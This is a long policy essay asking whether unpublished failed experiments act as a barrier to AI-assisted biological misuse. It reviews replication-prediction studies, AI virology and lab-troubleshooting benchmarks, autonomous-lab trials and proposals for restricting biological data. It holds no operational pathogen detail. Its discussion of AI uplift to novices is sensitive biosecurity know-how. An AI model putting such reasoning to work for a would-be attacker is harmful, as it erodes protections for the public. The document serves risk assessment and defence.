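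An agent might do better with some human help. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, tested this in April 2023 with prediction markets on 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields. Only algorithms traded in some markets, while in hybrid markets the same algorithms traded alongside researchers. Three of the fields also had markets with only people. Ninety-seven researchers took part in the study.

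The algorithms followed simple trading rules and weren't language models. Each rule was based on 41 features of a paper, such as its statistics and where it appeared. The team had trained the algorithms on 402 earlier replications.

The hybrid markets had smaller average errors than the algorithms alone in four of the six fields and larger ones in marketing and education. People alone did much better than either in psychology but worse in sociology. Each field had five claims, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

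A more basic problem is that the algorithms discounted every claim by about the same amount, and by too little. They predicted that all 30 claims would replicate, at published prices between 0.61 and 0.76, but 17 did. Reviewers on PREreview, a site for public comments on new papers, point out that such a market behaves like a constant guess (they used AI models to help write the review).

The hybrid markets predicted some failures but got only 16 of the 30 claims right. They do slightly better when the claims are ranked by final price, with an AUC of about 0.65, compared with 0.62 for the algorithms alone. Both are probably a little better than guessing, but 30 claims are too few to be sure. Adding trained researchers helped little, which matters for the protective argument because a novice working with an agent would have less knowledge to contribute.

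### Predicting experiments in the natural sciences

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) came closer to laboratory biology. It contains 405 tasks based on experiments in papers published after March 2025, half in biology and the rest in physics and chemistry. In each task, the model reads a description of an experiment and must say what happened. Depending on the task, it chooses from a list, writes a short explanation, or gives a number that must fall within a range set by experts. The models had no web access, so they couldn't look up the papers.

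The 15 models got between 14% and 26% of the answers right. Human experts, working in their own specialities, got about 20%. Guessing at random on the multiple-choice questions and getting everything else wrong would give roughly 10% to 13%, so neither the models nor the experts could predict much.

The experts were better than the models at judging which outcomes they could predict. Sehwag and colleagues asked both groups to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without doing the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they rated lowest to about 80% on those they rated highest. The models' accuracy stayed at around 20% whatever rating they gave.

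The models also did better on the tasks that experts rated feasible, even though the models' own ratings did not predict their success. Someone with training could therefore use a model's forecasts selectively, but a novice who relied on the model's stated confidence could not. This supports the view that overstated claims obstruct novices more than experts.

Relevant background facts that experts had selected raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, but background notes that the models wrote themselves usually lowered it. A literature agent has to decide for itself what is relevant, although it can look for real papers instead of relying on memory.

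*SciPredict* doesn't directly test whether an agent can spot overstated claims. The models had to predict a result from scratch, whereas a literature agent can see the published result and judge whether to believe it. The answers counted as correct also came from recent papers, whose findings may not replicate. If a paper overstated an effect, a model that predicted the true size would have been marked wrong.

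### Newer models

The newest models in *SciPredict* were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and later models may judge their own answers better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested how well models do this on general questions. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 76% correctly and had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.103, close to the one human tester's 0.105. If it had been 76% confident in every answer, its score would have been about 0.18, so it was usually more confident when it was right.

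Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, scored 0.251. With its accuracy of 58%, it would have scored slightly better, at 0.244, by giving every answer the same confidence. Self-assessment therefore seems to have improved quickly on questions with known answers, but it may not have improved as much for experiments that nobody has done.

Vivalt's study of economics, described earlier, is the best sign that agents might be able to tell overstated claims from sound ones. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts of treatment effects were more accurate than guessing the average effect each time, which it could not have achieved just by discounting every claim equally. But in the study by Wang and colleagues, language models forecast clinical trials no better than simple statistical methods did.

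*TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which has AI models design experiments on simulated versions of real laboratories, is less encouraging. The strongest model averaged less than 50 points out of 100. The most common experimental error by Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was accepting an explanation without running a test that could rule out the alternatives. An agent that accepts explanations too easily in its own work may do the same when it reads papers, though wrong explanations matter less to a practical project.

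Nobody seems to have published a test of whether current agents can predict which findings in laboratory biology will replicate. The contest is the closest substitute, but it allowed any automated method, so its results don't show what the best agents of 2026 could do with full papers and web access.

### From social science to biology

Most of the evidence on telling overstated claims from sound ones comes from fields where replications fail for different reasons than they do in biology. A psychology experiment may fail to replicate because the sample was small or the participants came from another country. A biology experiment may fail because of the batch of cells or an unstated temperature, neither of which would appear in the statistics that the contest teams received.

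The share of sound claims may also be lower in biology. If only 30% of claims were sound and an agent improved the odds as much as the third-round systems did, about 44% of its top-rated claims would be sound. If it did as well as the second-round systems, about 55% would be. Either would be a real improvement on choosing at random, but about half the claims the brewer tried would still fail.

Training a system for biology would be difficult because there are so few replications to use as examples. The Brazilian project produced usable replications of 45 experiments and the cancer project completed 50, while the hybrid-market team had 402 replications from the social sciences. General-purpose language models may need fewer examples, but researchers would still need new replications to test them.

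Those replications would have to be unpublished, so that models couldn't have been trained on the results or find them online. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had models play the participants in 14 psychology and economics studies instead of asking directly for the outcomes. But the replication results had been public since 2018, so the models could still have been trained on them.

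The best well-supported result was an F1 score of 0.77, which combines the share of the model's predicted successes that were right with the share of real successes it found. Nine of the 14 studies had replicated, so predicting success for all of them would have scored 0.78. The method also wouldn't transfer to biology, because it relies on a language model imitating people who answer questionnaires, and a model can't stand in for a yeast culture in the same way.

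SCORE published its outcomes in April 2026, so newer models may have memorized those too. Old replication projects are therefore a poor way to show that the counterargument is right.

In one respect, however, the contest was harder than most practical projects, because teams had to judge individual findings, mostly from a single paper's statistics. An agent choosing a method for the brewer can look for an established one, and needs to forecast only if none exists. The evidence suggests that it would then choose somewhat better than chance but still often be wrong.

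## Whether agents can infer what was never published

Even an agent that chooses well among published methods can't tell the brewer what other people tried and why it failed, because neither people nor agents can look up a failure that nobody recorded. As Lee points out, language models have made recorded failures much easier to find. An agent still has to infer unrecorded ones from other evidence or repeat the experiments.

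Inferring that failures exist is easier than identifying them. Lee describes a review of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve fluid-flow equations. In 93% of them, the authors claimed to beat the standard methods, but 79% of those claims relied on a comparison with a weak competing method. The reviewers concluded that researchers almost never publish when machine learning does worse. They inferred this from published papers alone, but their conclusion doesn't identify any of the abandoned projects that someone planning a new one would want to know about.

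### What silence can reveal

A lack of follow-up is one clue that a claim failed, because laboratories tend to keep using methods that work and quietly drop those that don't. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an explanation after new evidence, shows how much an agent can learn from this:

P(fails | no follow-up) = P(no follow-up | fails) × P(fails) / P(no follow-up)

Suppose that 40% of published claims about yeast fail, and that 60% of the failing claims and 20% of the sound ones go without follow-up. Out of 100 claims, 24 failing ones and 12 sound ones would then have no follow-up.

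| Claim | No follow-up | Some follow-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Sound | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

Of the 36 claims without follow-up, 24 (67%) fail, compared with 25% of claims with some follow-up. A brewer who uses only methods that other people have followed up therefore raises the chance of picking a sound one from 60% to 75%, without reading what the later papers found.

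But scientists also ignore claims because they are dull or expensive to test. Suppose they ignore half of all claims, sound or not, for these reasons, and follow up the other half at the rates in the table. Then 80% of failing claims and 60% of sound ones get no follow-up, and the probability that an unfollowed claim fails drops from 0.67 to 0.47, barely above the agent's starting estimate of 0.40. An agent that could recognise the dull and expensive claims could exclude them and recover the 0.67 for the rest, but it would learn nothing about the claims it excluded.

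A lack of published follow-up could even suggest that a claim is true. If false claims tend to be more surprising, more laboratories may test them, and the claims that nobody follows up may be mostly ordinary and true. The rates of follow-up for true and false claims probably differ between fields, and hardly anyone has measured them. The fruit-fly project can't settle the matter, because it tested few claims without follow-up that weren't already under suspicion.

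Combining clues helps if they are independent. If the laboratory that invented a method also stopped using it, and this too is three times as likely when the method fails, the probability of failure rises from 0.67 to 0.86. But the clues may share a cause. A laboratory that closed will have stopped using all its methods, whether or not they worked, and may have been the only one interested in the subject.

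Even then, the brewer learns only which methods to avoid, not how to fix them.

### Practical knowledge that papers leave out

Diagnosing a failure takes practical knowledge, and several tests measure how much of it language models have. The best known is the 2025 Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Experts wrote its 279 questions about solving laboratory problems. Answering each one correctly means picking out every true statement from a list of 4 to 10, so guessing seldom works. Zhang and colleagues report that the leading model in the original study outscored 94% of the expert virologists, even in their own specialities.

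Some models may do well on such a test by remembering published advice. OpenAI tried to rule this out with TroubleshootingBench, which uses procedures that aren't available online. Scientists with doctorates wrote procedures they had used, and if one came from a publication, they had to change several of its steps. They then introduced realistic mistakes and described how the experiment went wrong. The model has to find and correct the error.

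The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that when the test was new, every model scored below a threshold of 36.4%, the 80th percentile among 12 experts. About a year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after adjusting for questions it refused to answer. OpenAI now thinks the test may be getting too easy to be useful.

Sivakumar and Singhal (2026) came closer to testing reconstruction in *BenchBench-Protocol*. They built 149 tasks from the differences between published protocols and the versions that scientists actually used. To do well, a model must work out a change that the published protocol doesn't contain. But many of the changes adapt a protocol to a new experiment, so a model can score well without finding anything wrong with the original.

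Another OpenAI test, LabWorkBench, uses private laboratory data to assess whether models can connect changes in a procedure with their results. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* describes it alongside a model specialised for the life sciences.

| Test | Human score | Best recent AI score |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22% (experts) | 57.8% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th percentile of experts) | 48.4% (GPT-6 Astra) |
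| BenchBench-Protocol | – | 59.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
| LabWorkBench | – | 63.2% (GPT-Rosalind) |

The 57.8% excludes questions that Astra refused to answer, which would inflate its score if those were the harder ones. Even so, the gap between models and experts is large, and it isn't limited to one company's models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the top five models scored within one percentage point of each other on a related test. Code World Model, which is designed for programming, performed roughly as well as human experts on the text-only part of the virology test, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026).

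A model that scores well can diagnose a problem from a clear description, sometimes in a procedure it has never read. This matters for the protective argument because unstated conditions seemed more likely than inflated claims to stop a practical project. If models can work out some of those conditions from general principles and other kinds of writing, gaps in papers are less of an obstacle than they were.

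These tests don't show that the models have inferred failures nobody understood. Each question needs an answer key, so the tests can include only mistakes that an expert can already explain. Many of those mistakes are probably common, and someone has written about them somewhere.

High scores also don't mean that a user will succeed in the laboratory. In a test question, an expert has already noticed what went wrong and described it accurately, whereas a novice may not know which details to mention. A real failure can have several causes, and acting on the right diagnosis may still require manual skill. Leading models outscored most experts on the virology test by mid-2025, but in the trial by Hong and colleagues that summer, people with AI completed the core tasks no more often than people without it.

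### Predicting unpublished results

Predicting unpublished experimental results is a harder test of inference. OpenAI gave Astra laboratory measurements for about half of 411 variants of a well-studied human protein and asked it to predict the rest. Astra's average R² was 0.40, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. The previous model scored 0.30. After consulting 14 outside experts, OpenAI had provisionally set 0.60 as the score that would indicate a worrying capability.

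In another test, the model was given five similar protein designs, all rated highly by a standard prediction program, and had to identify which would bind to the target. Only one in each set did, though the model wasn't told how many. Astra got 0.0% right and its predecessor 7.6%. OpenAI has retired this test, partly because some earlier versions of the model inferred from the name of a computer setting that there was a single right answer. That leak could only have raised scores, so it can't explain Astra's score of zero.

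These results concern the behaviour of proteins, and predicting whether a whole procedure will fail might be easier or harder. But they suggest that models are much better at recognising a familiar mistake than at working out a new result from theory, even when given half the data.

According to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a blog post whose author remains sceptical, the International AI Safety Report is more optimistic and argues that AI "co-scientists" can independently rediscover findings that haven't yet been published. A rediscovery would be good evidence that a model can infer things that aren't in the published literature. But its value to a user depends on how many wrong suggestions the model made alongside it, and finding something that works is a different task from listing what doesn't.

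### What models learn from recorded failures

Models could learn from failures if these were recorded, and a chemistry study measured how much. In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) started with a language model that predicts the product of a chemical reaction. It was trained on almost 400,000 reactions from US patents, which mostly record successes. They then tried to improve its predictions for one narrow class of reactions.

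They trained the model further in two ways. One was ordinary fine-tuning on successful reactions only. The other was reinforcement learning, in which a second model learned to tell successful reactions from failed ones and rewarded the first for predictions that looked like successes. The table shows how often each version correctly predicted the product of a successful reaction.

| Available examples | Fine-tuning on successes | Reinforcement learning with failures |
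|---|---|---|
| 22 successes, 748 failures | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| 220 successes, 748 failures | 68.5% | 63.2% |

With only 22 successes, fine-tuning didn't improve the model, while adding the failures gained 3.6 percentage points. But with 220 successes, fine-tuning did better than the method that used failures. Having ten times as many successes added almost 14 points, far more than adding 748 failures did. The gain from failures was also unstable, and the method worked poorly in one of five random splits of the data.

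The team created the failures in this first dataset artificially, by moving one atom of the correct product to the wrong place. According to Toniato and colleagues, a model learns more from near misses like these than from random wrong answers because they show where the boundary between success and failure lies. The team also tested the method on real experiments, many of which had produced almost nothing. When successes were scarce, including the failures raised accuracy from 61.0% to 64.4% on the data used to tune the models, and from 42.7% to 44.1% on a separate test set, where accuracy was based on the model's top ten predictions.

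Artificial failures could in principle make up for unpublished ones, since nobody has to report them. They worked here because chemists knew every right answer within a narrow class of reactions, so any other answer was certainly wrong. Usually nobody has that knowledge. *Enhancing chemical synthesis* (Chen and Li, 2024) used negative sampling because databases drawn from the literature contain few reactions with low yields. This technique typically treats combinations that nobody has reported as failures. It again infers failure from silence and has the same weakness, because some of the unreported combinations would have worked if anyone had tried them.

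The chemistry results give some support to both sides. Training without failures made the AI models worse, as the protective argument assumes, but the difference was a few percentage points, and more successes could outweigh it. The models were also specialised and trained on reactions written in a standard notation. Lee cites the work as a reason to publish failures, but concedes that a language model may not benefit from reading about failures as a senior scientist benefits from having experienced them.

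A review of AI in chemistry, *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a model could pick out reactions that seem likely to fail, and automated equipment could run them to check. This could fill the gap without waiting for other scientists to publish.

### Agents that run their own experiments

An agent connected to a laboratory can find out directly what fails. OpenAI has published two studies of this with outside partners, both on harmless tasks.

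In *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, had GPT-5 try to improve a routine procedure for copying DNA in bacteria. In each round, the model proposed 8 to 10 versions of the first stage, scientists carried them out, and the results went into the next prompt. After five rounds and 44 reactions, plus tests of 13 versions of a later stage, the best combination produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard procedure from the same amount of DNA.

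The process had its own small publication bias, because only the best results went into the next prompt. The scientists measured each version only once at first, so the model kept building on results that were partly luck. When they retested the top eight versions from the first stage, many of the effects shrank, as published effects do in replications. But the scientists could check their own inflated results within days, and they picked a version whose effect held up when retested.

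The second study, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), was far larger. It connected the model to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. Cell-free synthesis makes proteins in a mixture of chemicals and cell extract instead of in living cells, and its cost depends on many ingredients that affect each other. Over six rounds and about six months, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures. It cut the cost of a standard test protein from $698 per gram, the best published result, to $422, a 40% reduction.

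The model designed the first round from what it had learned in training, without seeing any papers or earlier results. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the project's preprint by Smith, Wong and colleagues, explains that the robots tested each mixture four times and sent the yields back to the model. Poor yields were included, so the model had a record of failures that no journal would have printed. It learned, for example, that one additive made no difference and that cheaper relatives of two ingredients couldn't replace them.

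The feedback also helped to distinguish bad mixtures from bad measurements. In its early notes, GPT-5 flagged supposedly identical reactions with very different yields. Ginkgo's staff changed some of the chemical stocks so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, which kept some good mixtures from looking like failures. The typical variation on a plate fell to 17%, compared with more than 40% in the cases GPT-5 had flagged.

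There was also some sign of reconstruction. Before anyone showed the model the leading preprint on cheap cell-free synthesis, it had suggested several of the ingredients that made that work succeed. They were among more than 20 suggestions, so the model had narrowed the search, but only experiments could show which were useful.

Testing also seems to have been a better guide than an AI reviewer. In the first three rounds, Smith and colleagues had another language model act as a senior scientist and score the proposed designs. Some of the best mixtures came from high-scoring designs and others from low-scoring ones, and costs kept falling after the team stopped using the scores. The study wasn't designed to test the reviewer, so this evidence is only suggestive.

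Both studies come from companies that sell the technology, and neither included a comparison group of scientists working without AI. The results are also narrow. When Smith and colleagues used one of their mixtures to make 12 other proteins, only six had yields high enough to detect in a standard laboratory test.

### Why feedback weakens the effect of biased papers

An agent's own experiments gradually outweigh what it learned from the literature. Suppose a yeast treatment works 20% of the time, but papers report nine successes in ten. If the agent gives those papers the same weight as ten experiments of its own, it starts with an estimate of 90%. After 40 experiments with 8 successes, the estimate falls to 34% (17 out of 50). After 200 experiments with 40 successes, it is 23%, close to the true rate, because the papers now make up less than a twentieth of the evidence.

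The literature still influences which experiments the agent tries. If every paper leaves out an essential ingredient and the agent never thinks of adding it, more tests of the same ingredients won't help. In the Ginkgo project, results improved sharply in the round when the model first got the leading preprint and internet access. In that round it also got data-analysis tools, more detailed results and better biological materials, so nobody can say how much the papers contributed.

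Feedback also has to be quick, cheap and easy to interpret. In both OpenAI studies, the goal was a single number that the laboratory could measure within days. Many projects need weeks for each attempt, or have no such measure, so researchers learn only that the final result is bad.

### Who can get this feedback

GPT-5 was publicly available, so the laboratory was the scarce part of the Ginkgo project. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' instructions, prepared and loaded the materials, and bought the extra ingredients specified in the model's output. Software checked every design and allowed only variations on one procedure, so an outsider could not have used the same system to explore freely.

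Companies also restrict some of the models. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind only to approved organisations that do legitimate research and have safety oversight and secure access. Its general models refuse some biology questions, which is why Astra's score on TroubleshootingBench rises after the adjustment for refusals.

But an agent doesn't need robots to learn from experiments. The Red Queen Bio study involved only 57 initial reactions, all done by hand, and many ordinary molecular biology laboratories could manage that many. The scientists needed enough skill to get meaningful results, which is what a novice has the most trouble with.

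Suppose that half the methods an agent suggests are sound and the rest never work. A sound method succeeds 90% of the time for a trained brewer but only 20% of the time for a beginner. After one failure, the trained brewer can be 91% sure the method is bad, while the beginner can be only 56% sure. The beginner would need about ten failures in a row to be as confident.

A control experiment, using a method already known to work, can help show whether a failure is due to the new method or the person carrying it out. The Ginkgo team included controls on every plate, and an agent could easily suggest one to a beginner. If the control also fails, the beginner learns that something is wrong with their technique or materials, but still doesn't know whether the new method works.

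## Whether leaving failures unpublished is a sound safeguard

Publication bias harms honest research, and nobody designed it as a safeguard. If it nevertheless protects against biological misuse, the scientists who want to end it are proposing to remove that protection. Funders would have to weigh every plan to publish more null results against the help it might give an attacker, and journals would have a security reason to keep rejecting null results.

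### The case for publishing failures

Scientists who don't know that an experiment has failed elsewhere may waste time and money running it again. Curry, Mercado-Lara and colleagues (2025), in *Ending publication bias*, add that missing null results can put patients at risk by distorting the evidence from clinical trials. Their 43-author statement came out of a workshop held by an American government institute that funds brain research. In *Publishing negative results is good for science*, Bik (2024) argues that the problem is also ethical, because some of these experiments are done on animals and people.

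Lee cites an estimate that 85% of research spending is avoidably wasted, partly because scientists overlook earlier evidence. That figure covers every kind of waste, so it doesn't show how much publishing failed experiments would save.

Curry and colleagues also warn that AI models trained on incomplete data can magnify the distortion. Chauhan proposes a database of null results that AI systems could search, and describes a well-documented failure as a guide to where not to spend experimental effort next. Each record would give the hypothesis, procedure, outcome and size of any effect, with links to the original plan and the source.

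Lee is more selective, and thinks a sound experiment that finds no effect is almost always worth publishing, but a failure caused by a flawed method is worth publishing only if others are likely to make the same mistake. He warns that publishing many careless reports could be worse than leaving failures unpublished. Curry and colleagues add that scientists tend to abandon a disappointing project before checking the failure as thoroughly as they would check a success, so many unpublished failures would need more work before anyone could trust them.

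Some critics think the problem is less serious. Curry and colleagues cite one who says many fields have little evidence of a crisis, and two who argue that further research exposes more false positives than people assume. If these critics are right, publishing failures would bring smaller benefits, but biased papers would also give less protection against misuse.

### What funders and journals have done

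Reformers have long tried to get failures published. The *Journal of Negative Results in BioMedicine* started in 2002 and closed in 2017 without receiving an impact factor, the citation score that many scientists use to choose a journal. *Ten Points to Improve Reproducibility and Translation of Animal Research* says that reviewers often demand more control experiments for a negative finding than for a positive one.

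The institute that hosted the workshop checked the policies of 215 neuroscience journals and found that 180 did not explicitly welcome null results. Only 14 appeared to accept them without extra conditions. Preprint sites, where scientists post papers before peer review, make publishing easier, but null results are still underrepresented there.

Some journals and research organisations are trying to change this. *Access Microbiology* has an initiative to collect and publish negative results in its field. In April 2026, a working group of CoARA, a coalition for reforming how institutions judge researchers, suggested giving scientists credit for this work in *Evaluating negative and null results* (2026). Curry and colleagues want funders to require scientists to report every outcome, and suggest piloting a one-page summary of null results for reviewers to read when the scientist next applies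 for funding.

Much of this is still a proposal, and Curry and colleagues call earlier efforts "fragmentary and largely unsuccessful". Publication bias will probably last for years whatever anyone decides about security.

### How a record of failures could help the wrong person

A list of failures saves effort for anyone who has it. Suppose there are ten methods for one step in brewing and two of them work. A brewer who tries them in random order, and can tell after one attempt whether a method works, will need 3.7 tries on average. The general formula, for N methods of which K work, is:

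Average tries = (N + 1) / (K + 1)

If a database rules out five of the eight bad methods, the average falls to 2 tries. For a project with five such steps, the total falls from about 18 to 10.

Failure reports could help a beginner even more than an expert. With the numbers in the previous section's example, a beginner would learn about as much from a report that a trained brewer had failed with a method as from ten failures of their own. This is probably the best reason to treat some failures as sensitive, since the protective argument is mainly about people who can't diagnose their own mistakes.

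But a list of dead ends helps much less when there are many other options. If 20 methods out of 1,000 work, ruling out five bad ones lowers the average number of tries needed to find a working one only from 47.7 to 47.4. The list also doesn't contain a working method or teach anyone how to carry one out.

A large collection could also be useful for training AI. Lee cites an experiment in which a generative model trained only on failed attempts became many times more likely to succeed at tasks where success is rare. The chemistry results in the previous section were much more modest, so the value of such data seems to depend heavily on the task.

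Few biosecurity authors appear to discuss null results as sensitive information, but some have made broader arguments that would apply to them. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) describes a workshop on how to share computational biology safely. Some participants worried about information that seems harmless because it is obscure, but becomes riskier once AI systems can find it and combine it with other material. One suggested that reviewers consider what a new result makes possible when added to those already public. A database of failures could raise this problem, because thousands of records together can narrow the search even if each reveals almost nothing.

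Publishing can also improve safety. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), which is mainly about AI research, considers whether a publication would help attackers more than the people trying to stop them. It suggests extending the analysis to accidents, such as an outbreak from a laboratory with poor safety standards. Published failures would presumably help such laboratories avoid repeating others' mistakes.

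### Restricting a narrow band of data

A compromise is to publish most failures and restrict only the few that could do serious harm. The best-developed proposal for restricting biological data is the Biosecurity Data Level framework, which appeared in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, February 2026). A related paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out the details.

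The framework has five levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The others cover data about viruses that could help AI models learn dangerous capabilities, and the checks get stricter with each level. At the top levels, approved researchers would run their programs inside a secure system and take out only results that had passed a safety check. An independent board would write the rules, which would apply only to newly created data. Scientists would get decisions by a deadline and could appeal. Governments would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a major outbreak.

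Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues say only that the researchers endorsed controls on data to prevent harmful uses of AI.

In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the National Academies expect AI tools for biology to keep relying on large datasets, which suggests that restricting data could work. Bloomfield and colleagues also cite models that did worse on tasks involving viruses after their developers left out viral data. But they describe the levels in their framework as hypotheses that need testing, and accept that the framework would need revision if models could learn the same things from less sensitive data.

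The framework doesn't mention null results. It classifies data by what an AI model could learn from them, regardless of how the experiment turned out. A dataset showing which of 1,000 yeast strains grow faster also shows which ones don't, so restricting it would restrict its null results too. A written account of a failed procedure would probably fall outside the framework, which focuses on data used to train specialised biological models.

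The workshop participants didn't mention null results either when they discussed the risks of sharing research. Several wanted research to be shared openly unless there were strong reasons not to. Others stressed that someone would have to pay for controlled access and decide who counts as a legitimate user.

Deciding what belongs in the narrow band is also difficult. James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience told the workshop that reviewers of a sensitive report his company had written with Microsoft disagreed widely about the risks. The most cautious reviewers had the most influence, because information tended to be removed until everyone was satisfied. Failures might be even more likely to be removed in such a review, since few people would fight to keep a null result in a paper.

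Automated screening isn't yet a good substitute for human judgement. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (2026), Sharma, Singh and colleagues used keywords to select papers from 52,713 biology preprints, then had a language model score 1,000 of those selected. The model flagged 232. If those 1,000 were typical of the selected papers, it would flag about 1% of the whole collection, which suggests the band could be narrow. But when the model scored the same papers three times, its scores fell short of the usual standard of reliability on all 17 criteria, and the team had no large-scale check by human experts.

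Sharma and colleagues recommend publishing summaries openly while controlling access to high-risk methods. None of their criteria concerns null results, but the same arrangement could work for failures. A public notice that a line of research had failed could keep honest scientists from repeating it, while only approved researchers could read the details. Even the notice would reveal some information, so the most sensitive failures might need to stay private.

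### Four tests of an accidental safeguard

Publication bias is hard to rely on as a safeguard because people can't easily measure its effect, control it, aim it at malicious users or count on it to last.

Researchers can at least estimate how biased the papers are. Chauhan wants developers of AI systems for science to report their "null-result coverage", the share of claims in a system's collection that describe a negative or failed result. But low coverage doesn't show that malicious users will fail. The four-group trial described earlier could measure the effect on a harmless project, though researchers would still have to guess how far the result applied to a dangerous one.

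Nobody controls how strong the bias toward publishing positive results is. It results from the choices of thousands of scientists and editors thinking about their careers and readers. A government could strengthen it in a dangerous field only by asking scientists to hide their failures. A funder that required grant holders to report every outcome might weaken the protection without anyone considering security.

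The bias also affects everyone who reads the literature. Suppose 1,000 honest brewers and one saboteur all attempt the five-step project, and each needs about 8 extra tries because failures went unpublished. The honest brewers then lose about 8,000 tries in total, compared with the saboteur's 8. Newcomers and isolated scientists are affected more, because well-connected specialists hear about failures from colleagues, as the fruit-fly researchers did.

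Bloomfield and colleagues discuss planting realistic but biologically impossible data in restricted collections as decoys. Opening a decoy would trigger an alert. They warn that decoys need careful design so that legitimate researchers don't use them by accident. Inflated claims in ordinary journals, by contrast, regularly mislead legitimate researchers, and reading one doesn't alert anybody.

Any protection that publication bias gives may not last, even though the bias itself has persisted for decades. Zhang and colleagues call expertise a natural barrier to hazardous experiments and argue that a general-purpose AI model can now supply some of that expertise. Models are getting better at diagnosing failed experiments, and agents that run their own experiments can find out what doesn't work without journals. Honest scientists also want AI that spots weak claims, so developers have good reasons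 to build tools that would remove the protection, even if they never think about misuse. Chauhan, for example, proposes a benchmark score that penalises an AI system for relying on a retracted paper without warning the reader.

Nobody knows how quickly this will happen. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the framework, told Axios that "we don't do a good job of predicting AI capability trends".

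Controlled access does better on these tests, but it isn't perfect.

| Test | Publication bias | Controlled access to a narrow band of data |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone measure its effect? | Nobody has yet | Partly, by training models with and without the data |
| Can anyone control it? | No | Yes for new data, if countries cooperate |
| Does it target malicious users? | No, it affects every reader | Mostly, though an approved user could still misuse the data |
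| Will it last? | Probably less and less as models improve | Unclear, since models may learn to manage without the data |

### Unreliable papers in a risk assessment

An AI company deciding whether to release a model might argue that few novices who use it will succeed, because they will rely on inflated claims. Whether that argument is fair depends on how the company measured the risk.

In a realistic trial, such as the one by Hong and colleagues, participants work with the literature as it is. If biased papers hold them back, the success rate already reflects that effect. Suppose 6% of novices with AI finish a project, and a company halves this to 3% to allow for biased papers. It would be counting the same obstacle twice, because the 6% succeeded despite those papers.

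Written tests, unlike laboratory trials, don't check whether a model's answers work in practice. If a model scores 60% on a written test, a company can reasonably say that fewer than 60% of its users would succeed in the laboratory. But poor manual skill and unstated conditions would also cause failures, so the company would need separate evidence of how many failures biased papers add. Without that evidence, a cautious assessment should not count biased papers as a safeguard.

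A low success rate doesn't show that a model adds little risk, since a model can double a novice's chance of success and still leave that chance low.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) evaluates studies of AI risk by whether they describe the threat, the risk and defences that exist without the model, the evidence that the model adds risk, and their own assumptions. It notes that one 2023 study of biological risk briefly mentioned obstacles such as a lack of information, but criticises the study for not analysing how future capabilities might change the result. By this standard, a company could count unreliable papers as an existing defence, provided it also estimated how long that defence would last.

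That estimate matters most if the company can't reverse its decision. A company that runs a model on its own servers can retest it every few months and add restrictions if the obstacle has weakened. But if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it can't take them back when someone later finds a way to make the model better at correcting inflated claims.

Unreliable literature may therefore help explain why few people succeeded in a realistic trial, but without such a trial, it is a poor reason to call a model safe.

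### What a temporary obstacle is worth

Defenders of the protective argument can reply that an obstacle can be useful without being deliberate or permanent. Suppose some disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and an obstacle lowers this to 0.6%. If the obstacle lasts five years, the chance of at least one disaster in that time falls from 4.9% to 3.0%. If it disappears after two years, the five-year chance still falls to 4.1%.

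The time gained may be more useful than these figures indicate. One point raised at the National Academies workshop was that slowing progress towards a bad outcome could give research on countermeasures a head start. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019), a paper about AI-generated fakes, similarly suggests that delaying the release of research can give society time to strengthen its defences.

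Evidence that unpublished failures hinder misuse would be a good reason to account for them in an estimate of today's risk. It would be a much weaker reason to leave failures unpublished throughout biology, since most of them have nothing to do with dangerous organisms. Delaying misuse also helps only if people use the time to prepare, and unpublished failures slow the scientists developing vaccines and treatments as well. A government that relaxed its other safeguards because of the bias toward positive results would have less protection once models learned to correct for that bias.

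The reply is strongest as an argument about the order of reforms. Someone at the workshop pointed out that scientists can always reconsider withholding a result but can never undo its open release. Funders could therefore start building databases of failures in the many fields that pose little risk, and wait to add results from the most sensitive research until controlled access is working.
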